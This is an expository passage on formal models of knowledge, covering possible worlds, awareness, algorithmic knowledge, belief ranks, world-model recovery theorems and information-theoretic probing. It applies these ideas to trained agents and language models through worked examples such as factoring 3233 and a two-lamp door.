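The same difficulty arises with people who operate machines. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013) applies the possible-worlds definition to them and argues that it credits operators with far more knowledge than anyone could expect. If an operator would need an hour of calculation to deduce a fault from the readings on a control panel, an analyst who uses K will still conclude that the panel has informed the operator of the fault.

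### Four repairs

Logicians often call information-based knowledge *implicit knowledge*, to distinguish it from explicit knowledge. Pucella's *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* traces the distinction to Rosenschein's contrast between facts that a machine stores in data structures and facts that its state merely carries.

Implicit knowledge has a standard model, possible worlds, but explicit knowledge has none. Halpern and Pucella compare four ways of modelling an agent that is not omniscient. Their models use worlds instead of the points of interpreted systems, and they allow the agent to be wrong about which worlds are possible.

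| Approach | The agent knows φ when | An agent that has not factored 3233 |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic list | φ is on a list of known formulas that the modeller attaches to the current world | "53 divides the number" is not on the list |
| Awareness | φ is true in every world the agent considers possible, and the agent is aware of φ | The formula is true in all those worlds, but the agent is not aware of it |
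| Algorithmic knowledge | the agent's algorithm returns "Yes" when given φ | The algorithm returns "?" |
| Impossible worlds | φ is true in every world the agent considers possible, including worlds that break the laws of logic or arithmetic | In some of these worlds, 53 does not divide the number |

Which approach to use depends on why the agent doesn't know the fact. Awareness suits an agent that lacks a concept, such as someone weighing the outcomes of a war who has never thought of one of them. The modeller can make the agent unaware of every formula that mentions the missing concept. Algorithmic knowledge works when the modeller can describe the agent's computation. But if Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper has decrypted her message and doesn't know the eavesdropper's method, Halpern and Pucella recommend awareness or a list, because she only needs to represent whether the decryption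 succeeded.

Impossible worlds work well for modelling someone who is unsure whether a large number is prime. She seems to consider two worlds possible, one where it is prime and one where it is not, and one of these must break the laws of arithmetic. It is often unclear which impossible worlds to include. Halpern and Pucella suggest describing them indirectly. For k numbers whose primality the agent cares about, the modeller starts with all 2^k combinations of prime and composite, then removes combinations as the agent computes more. This also models an agent that learns more without observing anything new.

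Logicians are still adding to these repairs. In the usual awareness logic, an agent that is aware of everything knows explicitly whatever it knows implicitly, so it is omniscient again. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) defines explicit knowledge more strictly, so that awareness and implicit knowledge together are not enough for it. *Knowledge on a Budget* (2026) has formulas for the evidence that a given resource makes available.

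*Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) limits how many layers of "she knows that he knows" an agent can handle. The paper applies this limit to a puzzle in which children with muddy foreheads see one another but not themselves, and must work out from repeated public questions whether they are muddy. With k muddy children, a child needs a depth of at least k − 1 to solve it. The limit doesn't explain how an agent could fail to know that 61 divides 3233. That statement contains no "knows", so its depth is zero, and even the shallowest agent in this logic knows it.

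### When the repairs agree

Without further restrictions, the four approaches are equally expressive. For any finite set of formulas, even one that contains both p and "not p", each approach can model an agent that knows exactly those formulas. With lists or algorithms, the modeller can write one that yields exactly those formulas. With awareness, she lets the agent consider no world possible. Every formula is then true in all the worlds the agent considers possible, because there are none, so the awareness set alone determines what the agent knows. With impossible worlds, she lets the agent consider only one world possible, in which exactly the chosen formulas are true.

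This is a weak success, because at this level of generality no law of knowledge holds. The equivalence also fails once the agent has to consider at least one logically possible world. Halpern and Pucella show that awareness then rules out knowing both p and "not p", since everything the agent knows must be true in that world. Lists and unrestricted algorithms still allow the agent to know both. Impossible worlds also guarantee that an agent that knows that it knows p knows p. Awareness does not, because what the agent is aware of may differ between worlds. If the agent must also count the actual world as possible, as in an interpreted system, awareness and impossible worlds again obey the same laws, which are propositional logic and the rule that whatever the agent knows is true.

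Adding probability makes them differ again. A probability distribution needs at least one world to spread over, so the set of worlds can no longer be empty. In awareness models, equivalent formulas have the same probability, because awareness restricts what the agent knows but does not change the probabilities. So an agent that holds 3233 and has tested nothing would assign probability 0 to "the number is prime". That is fine for an objective probability, but it is wrong for an agent's own degree of confidence. About a quarter of the odd numbers near 3233 are prime, so an agent that has noticed only that the number is odd could sensibly assign a probability of one quarter.

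Impossible worlds can represent this by putting a quarter of the probability on worlds where 3233 is prime. But an impossible world may make both a formula and its negation true, so their probabilities can add up to more than 1, and the only remaining constraint is that each lies between 0 and 1. If a neural network outputs probabilities, an analyst who wants to describe its mistaken confidence about a computable fact still needs something like impossible worlds, because awareness can only remove knowledge.

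### Knowledge algorithms

Of the four, algorithmic knowledge comes closest to asking what a machine does. Halpern, Moses and Vardi introduced it in 1994. Each agent has a *knowledge algorithm* A that takes a formula φ and the agent's local state ℓ, always halts, and returns "Yes", "No" or "?". The operator X stands for explicit knowledge:

X φ holds if and only if A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes".

In *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, "No" means that the agent does not know φ, and "?" means that the algorithm could not determine whether the agent knows φ. Neither answer gives explicit knowledge, and the logic does not distinguish them.

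The definition does not tie X to K, so an algorithm can return "Yes" for a false formula. An algorithm is *sound* if it returns "Yes" only when K φ holds and "No" only when K φ fails. Suppose an agent holding 3233 receives the query "the number has a factor between 2 and 60", and its algorithm divides by the primes in order but stops after ten divisions, at 29, without finding a factor. The algorithm is sound if it then returns "?", but unsound if it returns "No", because 53 is a factor and the agent therefore knows the formula in the sense of K. With a limit of sixteen divisions, the algorithm reaches 53 and returns "Yes".

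An algorithm that always returns "?" is sound, so soundness must be paired with a requirement to give definite answers. When the algorithm is sound, the agent implicitly knows everything it explicitly knows, and algorithmic knowledge becomes a case of awareness in which the agent is aware of exactly the formulas for which the algorithm returns "Yes".

The wording of the query matters more than the definition suggests. If the query had been "61 divides the number", the algorithm could have answered "Yes" after one division, even if the agent could never have found 61 itself. A formula can contain the hard part of the answer, so X applies to facts the agent can check as well as facts it can find. For a 600-digit number, checking a proposed factor takes a fraction of a second, while finding one may be infeasible. An analyst testing whether an agent can factor should therefore avoid queries that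 name the factors.

### Rules and coin tosses

Algorithmic knowledge is so general that it has almost no laws of its own. Pucella gets some by restricting the algorithm to *deduction*. The agent applies a fixed set of rules to its observations and explicitly knows whatever it can derive. The observations also determine which points the agent cannot distinguish, so both X and K depend on them. The modeller can derive the laws of X directly from the rules. For one agent and arbitrary rules, deciding whether a formula can be true is NP-complete, as it is in ordinary propositional logic.

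The standard example is the eavesdropper that Dolev and Yao described in 1983, who can take messages apart and decrypt them with keys he holds but cannot break a cipher. Suppose he intercepts a message encrypted with key 1, then the decryption key for key 1 encrypted with key 2, and finally the decryption key for key 2. He uses the third item to decrypt the second, which gives him the decryption key for key 1, and he reads the message. Without the third item, he cannot extract the message using his rules. He still has the message in the sense that it is inside something he has received, and under K he knows that he has it.

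A secure protocol should guarantee that Alice implicitly knows that the eavesdropper does not explicitly know the secret, so a designer needs both notions to state the requirement. The designer should use K for Alice's knowledge, because the protocol should settle the matter for her whether or not she works it out, and X for the eavesdropper's.

Many practical algorithms toss coins, so the same query can get different answers. Halpern and Pucella treat the sequence of coin tosses as an extra input, which makes the algorithm deterministic, and then ask how likely it is to return "Yes". An algorithm is *(α, β)-reliable* for φ if it returns "Yes" with probability at least α in every state where φ is true and at most β in every state where φ is false. If it always returns "Yes" or "No", and the agent's state does not already rule out φ, a "Yes" is evidence for φ with weight at least α/(α + β).

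Michael Rabin's test for prime numbers is (1, ½)-reliable, meaning that it always returns "Yes" for a prime and returns "Yes" for a composite number at most half the time. A "Yes" is therefore evidence of weight at least 2/3 that the number is prime, and a "No" proves that it is composite.

This weight is not the probability that the number is prime. For the agent that gave 3233 a probability of one quarter of being prime, a single "Yes" raises that probability only to 0.25/(0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4, assuming the worst case, in which the test returns "Yes" for a composite half the time. Ten independent runs that all return "Yes" would raise it to about 0.997. Halpern and Pucella similarly calculate that a "Yes" from a (0.999, 0.001)-reliable algorithm makes φ at least 90 per cent probable if it was at least 1 per cent probable beforehand. If φ had a prior probability of one in a thousand,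 the same "Yes" would raise it only to one half.

Modeling this also requires impossible worlds. If the number is part of the agent's local state, the ordinary model already settles whether it is prime, so the test cannot provide evidence about it. The extended model therefore includes both worlds where the number is prime and worlds where it is composite, and the agent's state is the same in all of them.

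### What a network's knowledge algorithm would be

Someone analyzing a neural network is not given a knowledge algorithm. Recent work on language models does use the words "explicit" and "implicit", but often with other meanings. In *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025), an explicit belief is a statement the model absorbed directly from its training data, and an implicit belief is one it derived. A conclusion the model has actually worked out is therefore implicit in that paper's sense but explicit in the logicians' sense. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, starts from the premise that neural networks lack explicit knowledge because they contain no explicit rules. She instead proposes *tacit knowledge*, a notion from the philosopher Martin Davies. X requires only a computation that returns "Yes", not stored rules.

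Researchers have applied the possible-worlds logic to language models more directly in tests of reasoning. *Beyond Memorization* (2026) gives models puzzles in the style of the muddy children, retold in seven stories. A solver computes the correct answers by listing every world consistent with the opening announcement and working out, round by round, which characters know their own status. The logic describes what ideal characters in the story would know, while the test reflects the model's own knowledge only through whether its answers are correct.

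The most obvious knowledge algorithm for a language model is to ask it. *Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) takes this view and defines a model's knowledge as its capability to produce factual outputs. The analyst must still choose the question. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses one prompt to request the answer, another to ask whether the model knows the answer, and a third to request the answer while permitting "I don't know". These are three different algorithms, and their results need not agree. The result also depends on the time allowed. A model may fail to find a factor of 3233 if it must reply at once, but succeed if it can write out sixteen divisions first.

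Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a questioned model behaves like a randomised knowledge algorithm. *KScope* (2025) classifies a model's knowledge of a question by the distribution of its answers. The model may consistently give one answer or vary between several, and the correct answer may or may not be among them. If no answer is more likely than the others, *KScope* classifies the knowledge as absent, which resembles the algorithm's answer "?". A model that consistently gives one wrong answer behaves like an unsound algorithm.

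Reliability helps to interpret such answers. Suppose that a network that has seen both lamps returns "Yes" to "Is the door safe?" with probability 0.9 in runs 00 and 11 and with probability 0.2 in the other two. Its "Yes" then has a weight of 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. If a network always returns "Yes", the weight is 1/2, which is no evidence. But α and β are bounds that must hold in every state, and a benchmark usually reports an average. *ClosureBench* (2026) shows how far an average can be from such bounds. It tests whether models follow a stated rule about what a missing record means, such as "this list is complete, so anyone absent from it has not paid". A baseline that always applies the same rule gets 70 per cent of all the questions right, but none of the core questions on which the answer changes with the rule.

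*ClosureBench* also gives a clear example of models failing to produce an answer that their input settles. When the prompt declares only some kinds of record complete, models tend to answer "unknown" about an entry missing from one of those kinds, although the correct answer is "false". The model knows in the sense of K that the statement is false, but as a knowledge algorithm it returns "?", which is sound but incomplete.

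Training can change when a model abstains. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) trains models on correct answers and adds an "I don't know" mark to each answer for which the model's knowledge score was previously zero. The mark then serves as "?", although the answer before it may be correct. A user who ignores the mark is using a different algorithm from one who reads it.

The analyst could instead fix a *readout* in advance, a rule that turns the network's internal numbers or output probabilities into an answer without any training. *Inside-Out* (2025) comes closest to the logicians' definition because it defines knowledge relative to a method of scoring answers, such as multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to each token of an answer. Under this definition, the model knows the answer to a question to the extent that it scores correct answers above plausible wrong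 ones. Researchers can therefore compare a score based on the model's internal state with one based on its visible output. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly tries to find the limits of a model's knowledge without further training.

Readouts can disagree with what a model says. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) examined the scores that models gave to possible next tokens when they answered "unsure", and concluded that the models often retained the correct answer. This shows that the spoken answer leaves something out. However, a model that spread its probability over every prime below 60 would also give some to 53, so finding the right answer among the candidates is weak evidence of knowledge unless the wrong ones score lower. Scoring also supplies the model with the candidates, as the query about 61 did, and a network may rank 53 above 47 and 59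 yet be unable to produce it unprompted. The analyst chooses the scoring rule, the wrong answers and the threshold, and each choice can turn a "?" into a "Yes".

A trained probe is more flexible because it learns from labelled examples where to look in the activations, but this also makes it a doubtful knowledge algorithm. Halpern and Pucella allow a robot's algorithm to consult a distance sensor, but they warn that its answer must depend on the actual distance only through the reading, since the robot has no access to the distance itself. A probe's weights depend on correct labels that the analyst supplied and the network may never have had. If the activations store the two lamps in separate places, a sufficiently flexible probe can learn to compare them and report whether the door is safe, even if the network never does. With enough examples, a large probe could likewise learn to do trial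 division on a stored 3233. Even if its "Yes" is perfectly reliable, the analyst would still have to find out whether the network or the probe did the division.

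## Facts the agent relies on but is said not to know

Under K, agents have so far mostly counted as knowing facts that they could not compute. An agent can also count as not knowing a fact that it uses successfully every day. One small change to the door in the two-lamp world produces such a case.

### One run in a thousand

Suppose that in one run in a thousand the door has a fault that reverses the rule, so that the door is safe when the lamps differ and unsafe when they agree. The agent never sees the fault. The system now has eight possible runs, because each of the four pairs of lamp readings can occur with or without the fault.

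If the agent sees both lamps lit, its history fits two runs, one with a safe door and one with an unsafe door, so K "the door is safe" fails. The other three histories also fit one run of each kind, so the agent never knows whether the door is safe. Yet if it opens the door whenever the lamps agree, the door is safe with probability 0.999, and its network may be identical to the one that counted as knowing before. The only change is that the system now includes some runs this agent will probably never meet.

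Mutual information hardly changes. The history now leaves about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about safety, so it carries 0.989 bits instead of 1.

K also no longer distinguishes good agents from bad ones. An agent that ignores the lamps and tosses a coin does not know that the door is safe, and now neither does the agent that compares the lamps. If they were allowed to open the door only when they knew it was safe, both would wait forever.

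The analyst could leave the faulty runs out of the system, which restores the old verdicts. But in the run where the fault occurs, she will then say the agent knows that the door is safe when it is not. Or she could say the agent knows only a weaker fact, that the door is safe unless it is faulty, which is true at every point with this history. Friedman and Halpern treat unreliable sensors in a similar way. They treat the sensor's reading as the agent's observation and separately model the state of the world that the sensor measures. The agent then knows the reading, but not necessarily whether the lamp was on. This approach is consistent, but the agent is no longer said to know the fact it acts on, and an agent that perceives the world through cameras would know hardly anything except what its cameras recorded.

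A third option is to replace "true at every indistinguishable point" with "true with probability at least 0.99". The agent then knows that the door is safe when the lamps agree. Suppose, though, that it passes 1,000 such doors, the lamps agree at every one, and each door is independently safe with probability 0.999. The agent knows of each door that it is safe, but it does not know that they all are, because the probability of that is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37. Knowledge is then no longer closed under logical consequence, and what the agent knows may be false.

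### Knowledge in the weights

Most of what a trained network relies on is not in its observations. Suppose an electrician wires the door before anyone builds the agent. In half the runs the door is safe if the lamps match, and in the other half it is safe if they differ. Engineers then train a network in that building until it opens only safe doors, and deploy it for one more episode.

If an analyst takes the history of that last episode as the local state, that state does not determine whether the door is safe. The history "on, on" fits both a run with the equal rule, where the door is safe, and a run with the unequal rule, where it is not. The history carries 0 bits of information about safety, although the agent is right every time.

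The missing information is in the weights. They could not distinguish any points while every run contained the same trained network, but they can once training is part of each run. Suppose the local state consists of the weights and the episode's history, and training under the equal rule always produces weights that never occur under the unequal rule. Then the weights determine which rule holds, and the rule and the lamps together determine whether the door is safe, so the agent knows whether it is.

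| Runs in the system | Local state | Does the trained network know whether the door is safe? | Does an untrained network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either rule may hold | Episode history | No | No |
| Either rule may hold, and the trained weights always match it | Weights and episode history | Yes | No |
| The equal rule holds in every run | Episode history | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, the analyst includes only runs with the equal rule, perhaps because the building is wired that way. The history then settles whether the door is safe, so a network with random weights knows it just as the trained one does.

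The same choice arises with regularities other than wiring. A robot arm may rely on the fact that a cup falls when released. If every run in the system obeys the actual law of gravity, even an untrained arm counts as knowing that the cup will fall. To attribute any of this knowledge to training, the analyst has to include runs in which gravity works differently and ask what weights the arm would have learned in them. Nobody has trained an arm under those conditions, so her answer depends on a guess about the training process.

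Including the whole training history in the local state does not help. One training episode in which the lamps agreed and the door turned out to be safe settles the rule, so an agent with that episode in its history counts as knowing the rule even if the engineers had accidentally switched off learning and its weights never changed.

The weights are a better choice, but "always" in the table is a strict requirement. If one training run in a thousand fails and leaves a network under the unequal rule with weights that also occur under the equal rule, no network with those weights knows the rule. Random initial weights make this worse. Suppose engineers draw them from a bell curve, which excludes no value. If the steps of gradient descent are small enough and the curvature of the training loss is bounded, each step can be traced backwards from any weights. Any final weights could then have arisen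 under either rule, given a suitable starting point. K depends on every possible starting point, however unlikely, so no trained network knows the rule.

If the initial weights are fixed, however, the agent will generally know the rule after one tiny training step. Data from the two rules push the weights in different directions, so the weights already show which rule holds, although the agent's behaviour has barely changed. Two identical networks can therefore differ in whether they know how the door works just because the random seed was fixed for one and not the other.

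### Adding belief

Suppose the fault is present, the lamps agree, and the agent opens the unsafe door. The natural explanation is that it took the door to be safe. K cannot express this, because an agent can know only what is true. Using K, we can say only that the agent does not know whether the door is safe, which is equally true of an agent that has seen nothing.

A network can also learn a rule that is only partly right. One that has learned "safe if both lamps are lit" treats the door correctly in runs 01, 10 and 11, but treats a safe door as unsafe in run 00. An analyst who could describe this error could predict that the agent will leave the door shut whenever both lamps are off. Being told only that the agent does not know that the door is safe would not be enough to predict this, since an agent may open a door without knowing that it is safe.

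Friedman and Halpern keep K and add belief alongside it. In the *Belief Revision* version, the analyst gives each run a rank, a whole number that measures how surprising the run would be. Rank 0 means unsurprising, and at least one run has it. The rank of a statement is the lowest rank of any run in which it is true. The agent believes p with *firmness* α if p has rank 0 and "not p" has rank α, where α is at least 1. When the agent observes something, runs that conflict with the observation get an infinite rank, and the other ranks shift down together so that the lowest is 0 again.

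In the lamp example, the four runs without the fault could have rank 0 and the four with the fault rank 1. After the agent sees both lamps lit, two runs remain, the normal one at rank 0 and the faulty one at rank 1. The agent therefore believes with firmness 1 that the door is safe, but does not know it. In the faulty run, the agent has the same local state and therefore the same belief, but the belief is false. If an alarm then reveals the fault, the normal run is ruled out, the faulty one moves from rank 1 to rank 0, and the agent knows that the door is unsafe.

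Friedman and Halpern (1999), in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II*, state that in a more general version of the framework, knowledge still obeys S5, and belief obeys the same laws except that beliefs can be false. An agent also believes whatever it knows, and if it believes something, it knows that it does.

The difference between knowing and firmly believing also affects how an agent responds to later evidence. Friedman and Halpern give an abstract example, restated here with lamp sensors. The agent ranks cases by how surprising they would be, with "both sensors work" at 0, "only the second works" at 1, "only the first works" at 2 and "neither works" at 3. It believes that both work. If it then observes that at least one is broken, the least surprising remaining case is that only the second works, so it stops believing that the first works. Suppose instead that a technician had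 first shown it that the first sensor works. This would not have added any belief about the sensors, since the agent already believed it. But on learning that at least one is broken, the agent would stop believing that the second works.

Ranks can also describe a network that is wrong about the rule. An agent trained under the equal rule and then moved to a building with the unequal rule behaves as if runs with the equal rule had rank 0 and all others had rank 1. When the lamps agree, it falsely believes that the door is safe.

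However, the analyst supplies the ranks rather than deriving them from the network. If she gives the fault rank 1, every agent that keeps its full history believes that the door is safe when the lamps agree, including the agent that always waits and never compares them. Belief in this sense is also closed under logical consequence, so the agent that holds 3233 believes that 53 divides it. Ranking the runs solves the problem of denying knowledge to a reliable agent, but it still credits agents with too much. To attribute a belief to a particular network, the analyst needs ranks derived from that network, either from its activations, where researchers have looked for belief states, or from its behaviour.

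### Recovering a world model from behaviour

The strongest results about behaviour concern what agents know about how their environment works. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that anyone who can query a sufficiently general and competent agent can recover an approximate model of its environment from the agent's choices. The term "world model" has no settled meaning. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers apply it to learned simulators, video generators and models that predict observations and actions together, and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model. Richens and colleagues use it for any approximation, within a known error, of the probabilities P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. Such a model describes how likely an action is to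 lead from one state to another, but not which state the world is in.

They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent fully observes the state, that the transition probabilities do not change over time, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent is a deterministic policy that takes a history and a goal and returns an action. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action there, or several such sequences joined by "or". Its *depth* n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

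The assumption about competence is that, for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best that any policy could achieve. The number δ is the failure rate. Nothing in the theorem depends on how engineers built or trained the agent. Under these assumptions, the policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

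When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. Even for an agent with a high failure rate, the estimate becomes as accurate as we like if the agent stays competent at deep enough goals.

To see how the extraction works, let the two-lamp world repeat, with the lamps lighting afresh after every attempt. When the agent opens the door with both lamps lit, the door jams with probability 0.3, which the analyst does not know. She gives the agent a goal with two alternatives:

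- open the door now, and then get at most k jams in ten openings with both lamps lit; or
- wait now, and then get more than k jams in ten openings with both lamps lit.

The agent's first action commits it to one alternative, and the analyst needs to see only that action. For k = 2, the chance of at most two jams is 0.38 and the chance of more is 0.62, so an optimal agent waits. For k = 3, the chances are 0.65 and 0.35, so it opens. As the analyst raises k from 0, the agent's choice switches at k = 3, close to the median number of jams, and she estimates the probability of a jam as 3/10. The published pseudocode subtracts half a jam first, which gives 0.25. Ten openings take 21 subgoals. She repeats this for every combination of state, action and outcome.

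A weaker agent, with a failure rate of 0.5, may choose the less likely alternative as long as it is at least half as likely as the other. It could then switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, which gives estimates between 0.2 and 0.4. The theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.205 here.

The extraction can miss rare events. If the one-in-a-thousand fault strikes each opening independently, the chance of no fault in 100 openings is 0.905, so an optimal agent bets on "at most 0 faults" and the analyst estimates the fault's probability as 0. The fault first changes the agent's choice at 693 openings, a goal with 1,387 subgoals. Richens and colleagues point out that, at any finite depth, there can be rare transitions the agent doesn't need to learn. Since K fails if even one exception is possible, a recovered model that rounds their probability to 0 cannot establish that the agent knows, in the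 sense of K, what will happen when it opens the door.

The result depends on the agent being able to achieve goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover anything about the transition probabilities from an agent that is optimal only at goals it must achieve with its next step. If every action had the same effects, every choice would be optimal, so the choices of such an agent are compatible with any value of any single transition probability. In the original two-lamp example, the agent makes one choice and stops. Opening the door when the lamps agree is the better choice whether the door is then safe with probability 0.999 or 0.6, so we cannot tell which from the agent's choices.

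### Weaker assumptions

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided that the failure rate is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin between the two alternatives every time, which would still give at least half of the best chance of success but reveal nothing. The price is a looser bound. With N attempts and L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the error is at most

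√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N.

For the jamming door with ten openings and a failure rate of 0.2, the guarantee weakens from 0.16 to 0.37.

He also shows that much simpler goals are enough for deterministic agents. The analyst compares r jams in a row with s smooth openings in a row. An optimal agent prefers two jams in a row (probability 0.09) to ten smooth openings in a row (0.028), but prefers the ten smooth openings to three jams in a row (0.027). Those two choices place the probability of a jam between about 0.245 and 0.302. With N attempts, the error of this method shrinks as (log N)/N.

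His most surprising extension is to environments that the agent observes only partly or not at all. Suppose an agent cannot see either lamp, but its goals still refer to the lamps' real states. After its first action, it can do no better than act at random, because there is no time limit and random actions will eventually open the door with both lamps lit. Its only real decision is which alternative is more likely, and to judge this well it needs the probability of a jam. The analyst can therefore recover that probability from an agent that never knows whether a lamp is on or whether it has achieved its goal.

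Cifuentes takes this as a sign that the goals should be reconsidered. If they referred to the agent's observations instead, an agent that saw the same thing in every state could be optimal without any information about the transition probabilities. He also suspects that the result would not hold if speed were rewarded, because acting at random would no longer be optimal.

### Does the agent represent the model?

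The theorem translates naturally into K. Suppose the local state is the whole policy, and the system contains every environment that meets the assumptions, but only agents that are competent in their environment. Then "the probability of a jam lies in this interval" is true in every run with the same policy, so the agent knows it. The restriction to competent agents plays the same role here as the match between weights and rule in the table above. If the system also includes agents that have the same policy but perform badly because their environment is different, the agent no longer knows that the probability lies in this interval.

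The translation also shows that the theorem adds a connection to behavior that K lacks. A random network's history may settle a fact that makes no difference to anything the network does, but a competent agent's choices have to change when the probabilities change enough. The good regulator theorem of Conant and Ashby (1970) is often taken to establish something similar, but Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that a good controller acts deterministically. A controller that did the same thing in every state could satisfy the theorem, so by that standard the agent that always waits might contain a model.

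An analyst can recover the probability from the agent's choices even if the agent does not represent it. The agent could in principle be a lookup table that lists a first action for each goal. The number 0.3 would appear nowhere in the table, and the analyst would find it by locating the row where the action changes. Richens and colleagues argue that their procedure is cleaner than a trained probe, since it uses no labels and takes only the policy as input. They are right that the information must come from the agent. But the procedure finds where the action changes and divides by ten, and the agent need not be able to do either.

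How much this matters depends on how many goals the agent can handle. With only two states, two actions and a depth of five, there are more than 2^(2^20) possible goals, a number with over 300,000 digits, so no table could list them all. An agent that is competent at all of them must compute its choices, and the obvious way is to use something like the transition probabilities. But the proof relies on only a handful of goals per probability, and the goals in Cifuentes's version are short enough to write out, so a small table could store the agent's choices for them. A theorem that requires less competence therefore covers more agents, but gives less reason to think that a covered agent does more than store answers.

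The experiments do not settle this. Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure in a single, randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With goals up to depth 50, the mean error of the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents, but the procedure still worked. However, the agents were built to learn an explicit table of transition probabilities and plan with it. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover a model the agent already has, but does not test agents without such a table.

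The procedure can also find a false model. If the agent is competent relative to its own model instead of the real environment, the same queries recover that model. For example, an agent trained where the door jams with probability 0.3 would still switch at k = 3 after moving to a building where it jams with probability 0.6. This is close to reading off a belief, and the analyst doesn't have to supply any ranks. However, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it assumes that the agent has a model, which the original theorem was meant to prove.

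An agent may also have an accurate model that the procedure misses. If the agent plans badly, it fails the competence test, and the queries may return nonsense even though a probe of its activations might find the model. Some facts about the environment do not affect the transition probabilities. Suppose the two lamps always agree because the electrician has wired one to the other. The probabilities are the same whichever lamp controls the other, so an agent can be competent at every goal without any information about the direction of the wiring. It would need that information as soon as somebody cut the wire and forced one lamp on.

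Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy encodes a model. They do not claim that the agent uses the model to plan, and they explicitly decline to say what the agent knows about its environment.

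## How much information a limited reader can extract

Richens and colleagues recover a model of the environment from an agent's choices alone. Most researchers who study what a network represents instead train a probe on its activations and usually report the probe's accuracy. If a probe can predict from a language model's vector for a word whether the word is a noun or a verb, they conclude that the vector encodes part of speech. This conclusion has the same problem as K, because a network that merely preserves its input already contains all the information a probe could extract.

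### No more information than the sentence

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that a probe estimates mutual information. Let T be the part of speech of a word in a sentence, and R the vectors a network computes from that sentence. The probe gives each possible part of speech a probability. Its *log-loss* is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct answer, so the loss is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when p is 1. The average log-loss is never below H(T | R), and the excess depends on how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. H(T) minus the average log-loss is therefore a lower bound on I(T; R), and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex it is.

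The trouble comes from the law that processing never adds mutual information, known as the *data-processing inequality*. R is a function of X, so

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; X).

Now suppose that different sentences always produce different vectors. Then R determines X, which makes X a function of R, and the same law gives

I(T; X) ≤ I(T; R).

The two quantities are therefore equal, and the vectors hold exactly as much information about part of speech as the sentence does. As with K, this holds even for a network with random weights. Pimentel and colleagues defended the assumption that different sentences get different vectors by noting that there are countably many sentences but uncountably many vectors of real numbers. If we ignore rounding, two sentences are therefore vanishingly unlikely to share a vector. The injectivity theorem later established a similar property for standard transformer language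 models.

If probing means estimating mutual information, we know the answer before we train the probe. We could still learn something about language from a perfect probe, such as how much the rest of a sentence helps to determine a word's part of speech, but we would learn nothing about the network.

Pimentel and colleagues nevertheless ran the comparison on multilingual BERT, a transformer from Google, in eleven languages. As a control they used fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For each estimate they trained 50 probes and kept the best. In English, part of speech has an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe on BERT left 0.23 bits of uncertainty and the best probe on fastText left 0.39, so BERT's advantage was 0.16 bits, or 4.4 per cent of that entropy. For part of speech, BERT was ahead in only five of the eleven languages, by at most 8.8 per cent. For grammatical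 relations between words, such as subject and object, it was ahead in all eleven, by at most 12 per cent.

In the other six languages, the estimated advantage for part of speech was slightly negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. BERT's vector determines the word, and the word determines the control, so BERT's vector must hold at least as much information about part of speech as the control does. With limited data, the probes on BERT had failed to extract all of it. The experiments measured how much a particular kind of reader could extract from the vectors, and Pimentel and colleagues concluded that future work should properly define this "ease of extraction".

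### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supplied a definition. It starts from a class V of models that the reader may use, such as all linear probes. Let H_V(T) be the lowest average log-loss that models in V can reach or approach when they predict T without any input, and let H_V(T | R) be the lowest when they receive R. The *usable information* that R holds about T, or *V-information*, is the difference:

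I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. The definition also requires that, for any prediction a model in V can make, V contains a model that ignores its input and always makes that prediction. This ensures that usable information is never negative.

Usable information does not obey the data-processing inequality, so processing data can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of messages encrypted with a public key that everybody knows. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, so the encrypted messages have the same mutual information with any fact as the plain text does. For a class of ordinary language-processing models, however, the encrypted messages hold almost no usable information, and decryption raises the amount sharply. *Data Checklist* by Zhang, Behzad and colleagues (2024) more cautiously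 describes such processing as making existing information more usable without creating any.

The measure is also asymmetric. If V contains every function a computer can calculate efficiently, two large primes hold full usable information about their product, but the product holds far less about the primes.

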